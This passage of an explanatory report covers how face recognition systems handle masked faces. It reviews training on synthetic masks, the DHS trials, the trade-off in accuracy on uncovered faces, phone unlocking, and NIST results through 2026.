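Mare, Georgescu and colleagues (2021) asked whether drawing the masks more realistically would help in *A realistic approach to generate masked faces*. They used Facebook's software for making Instagram filters, which fits the mask to a three-dimensional model of the face, so it stretches when the person laughs and its far side goes out of view when they turn their head. They also matched the mask's colours to the photograph. Six volunteers compared pairs of pictures and judged these masks more realistic than MaskTheFace's 88% of the time.

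The team then trained existing networks on different kinds of drawn mask and tested them on the real faces in MFR2:

| Masks in the training pictures | FaceNet, accuracy on MFR2 | ArcFace, accuracy on MFR2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | 91.4% |
| Plain black shapes | 93.0% | 94.2% |
| MaskTheFace | 95.2% | 94.3% |
| More realistic masks | 96.2% | 95.2% |

Training on the most realistic masks roughly halved the errors, so training on drawn masks does help with real ones. It is less clear how much the realism matters. The last two rows differ by about one percentage point, or eight or nine of the collection's 848 pairs, and each figure has a margin of error of about two or three points. A third network, VGG-Face, gained nearly three points from the more realistic masks. For ArcFace, even plain black shapes produced three-quarters of the total improvement, perhaps because they taught the network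 not to rely on the mouth.

Mare and colleagues suggest that black shapes did worse than drawn masks because a real mask still partly reveals the shape of the jaw and nose underneath. If so, a system that compares only the eyes ignores a little useful information.

Larger collections of real masked faces exist, but many are not public because of privacy rules. A 2021 competition used real masked pictures of 6,964 people, and its organisers had not released them when Mare and colleagues wrote their paper. Mahmoud and colleagues warn that many available collections contain mostly men and mostly white or Asian faces, so a system could do well on them and still fail more often for everyone else.

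Tests on live volunteers also reveal camera failures, which drawing masks on old photographs can't fix. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition up to 96 percent accurate with masks* reports that the best system in the Department of Homeland Security's 2020 trial identified 96% of masked people, but one camera failed to take a usable picture in 6% of attempts on uncovered faces and 14% on masked ones. The matching software then failed to find a face in only another 1% of the masked cases, so a better camera would have helped that system far more than a better network.

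The iris scanner in the same trial got a picture from only 80% of people without masks and about two-thirds of people with them, even though masks leave the eyes uncovered.

The 96% rate also varied between groups. Even the best systems in the 2020 trial missed the department's 95% target for Black volunteers in masks, Biometric Update reported. The department made masks a particular focus again in 2021, testing 50 combinations of camera and software. Those two trials still seem to be the largest published tests of whole systems on people wearing their own masks.

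### The cost on uncovered faces

Mare and colleagues thought that training a network on masked faces would probably make it worse at recognising uncovered ones, so they suggested keeping two networks and using a mask detector to choose between them. Their detector was right 99.44% of the time, which they believed would guarantee the same performance with or without a mask. It comes close, but it would still send about 56 faces in 10,000 to the wrong network. The best algorithms wrongly reject only about 30 uncovered faces in 10,000, so the detector's mistakes could matter in a system that accurate, although the wrong network would still recognise many of the faces it received.

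The measured cost is small. Zhang and colleagues, several of whom work for the Beijing aviation technology company TravelSky, trained the same type of network with and without drawn masks on 15% of the pictures. They tested each version on 100,000 uncovered pairs and 100,000 masked pairs, setting the threshold for a false match rate of 0.01% each time:

| Training pictures | Accuracy, uncovered | Accuracy, masked |
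|---|---|---|
| No masks | 98.30% | 72.57% |
| 15% masked | 98.15% | 84.80% |

Training on masked faces raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points on masked faces and lowered it by 0.15 points on uncovered ones. If both kinds of error matter equally, this training is worthwhile when more than about 1.2% of the faces a system processes are masked. The first and second networks also had different learning rates, which could account for some of the difference. But when the team trained another network on masked faces at the first network's learning rate, the results were almost the same, at 98.22% on uncovered faces and 85.00% on masked ones.

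Anwar and Raychowdhury's retrained network recognised uncovered faces about as well as the original, and in some comparisons slightly better. They suggested that the pictures of masked faces had stopped the network from memorising details of its training photographs. Their network was much less accurate to begin with, so it had more room to improve.

Doubling the number of layers in the network also helped, though less than adding masked pictures had. Zhang and colleagues' larger network scored 90.07% on masked pairs, their best result, and 99.06% on uncovered pairs. Masks still lowered accuracy considerably when the system had to search a database. With 10,000 people in the database, this network ranked the right person first for 98.2% of uncovered faces and 89.6% of masked ones. With 100,000 people, it did so for 96.1% and 80.2%. A larger database is more likely to include someone else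 with similar eyes, so the gap between masked and uncovered faces nearly doubled, from about 9 to 16 percentage points.

### Unlocking a phone in a mask

Many phone owners found several times a day that their phones didn't recognise them in masks. NIST warned that registering a masked face instead would make a stranger far more likely to unlock the phone. The stranger could put on a similar mask, and the phone would then be comparing two masked faces.

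Apple's first workaround, released in April 2021, let an iPhone that detected a masked face unlock if its owner was wearing an unlocked Apple Watch nearby. In March 2022, iOS 15.4 added an option for the iPhone 12 and later models to recognise a masked owner from the area around the eyes. The owner registers her face without a mask, so the phone doesn't have to compare two masked faces. Apple says on the settings screen that Face ID is most accurate when it uses the whole face.

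NIST's error rates don't apply directly to these phones, because NIST tests software on ordinary photographs, while an iPhone takes a picture and also measures the depth of the face with infrared light. If a phone rejects its owner's face, the owner can easily type a passcode instead.

### Masked faces in 2026

By the end of 2023, the best algorithms had almost closed the gap. Neurotechnology's *FRTE Face Masks Effects* summarises NIST's results as they stood on 20 December 2023, after 263 submissions. (NIST had renamed its test the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, or FRTE, that July.) Neurotechnology makes one of the algorithms, and its own results show how far a mid-ranking developer had come since July 2020:

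| NIST border photographs | False match rate allowed | Wrongly rejected, uncovered | Wrongly rejected, masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best algorithms, November 2020 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.3–0.5% | 2.4–5% |
| Best algorithms, December 2023 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.13% | 0.60% |
| Neurotechnology, July 2020 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.0% | 34.5% |
| Neurotechnology, December 2023 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.21% | 0.75% |

In December 2023 the best algorithm wrongly rejected 0.6% of masked travellers, with a false match rate ten times stricter than in 2020. The mix of masks may have differed, since the later figures combine five kinds and Neurotechnology's 34.5% was for a typical mask. But that can't explain the whole improvement, because in July 2020 Deepglint's algorithm, one of the best on masked faces, wrongly rejected 0.8% of people even when the mask left the nose uncovered.

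These results also help to separate the two ways masks cause errors. Most of the errors in 2020 must have come from the algorithms' unfamiliarity with masked faces, because developers later eliminated them even though masks still hid just as much of the face. Masks still made wrong rejections between four and five times as common for the best algorithms, and part of that increase is probably due to the nose and mouth being hidden.

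NIST's main results no longer include masked faces. Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification* lists six kinds of comparison in the October 2026 results, which cover 451 developers, and none involves masks. The six include police photographs taken at least 12 years apart, faces turned 45 degrees or more from the camera, and pictures from unstaffed kiosks. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* lists the same six for the March 2026 results.

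NIST may still run its separate mask test. Its overview page, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, still linked to a page on masks in March 2025, but the newest mask report listed there was from November 2020. In that report, NIST planned further work on database searches, real masks and differences between groups. In August 2025 it paused all its face recognition tests for several weeks to upgrade its computers and add new sets of photographs, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade* (2025).

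The hardest of the six current comparisons uses pictures from unstaffed kiosks, where people look down or stand partly out of the frame. The best algorithm wrongly rejects 3.34% of these uncovered faces at a false match rate of 1 in 100,000. That is more than five times the lowest such error rate for masked faces in 2023, even though the kiosk test allows ten times as many false matches. This suggests that the remaining trouble lies more with poor pose and framing than with masks.

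Some airports still have to deal with masks. Zhang and colleagues report that a high proportion of air passengers wear them at security checks, and they are developing their networks for use in Chinese airports. They have tested the networks only on a public collection of photographs and plan to repeat the work with pictures of real passengers.
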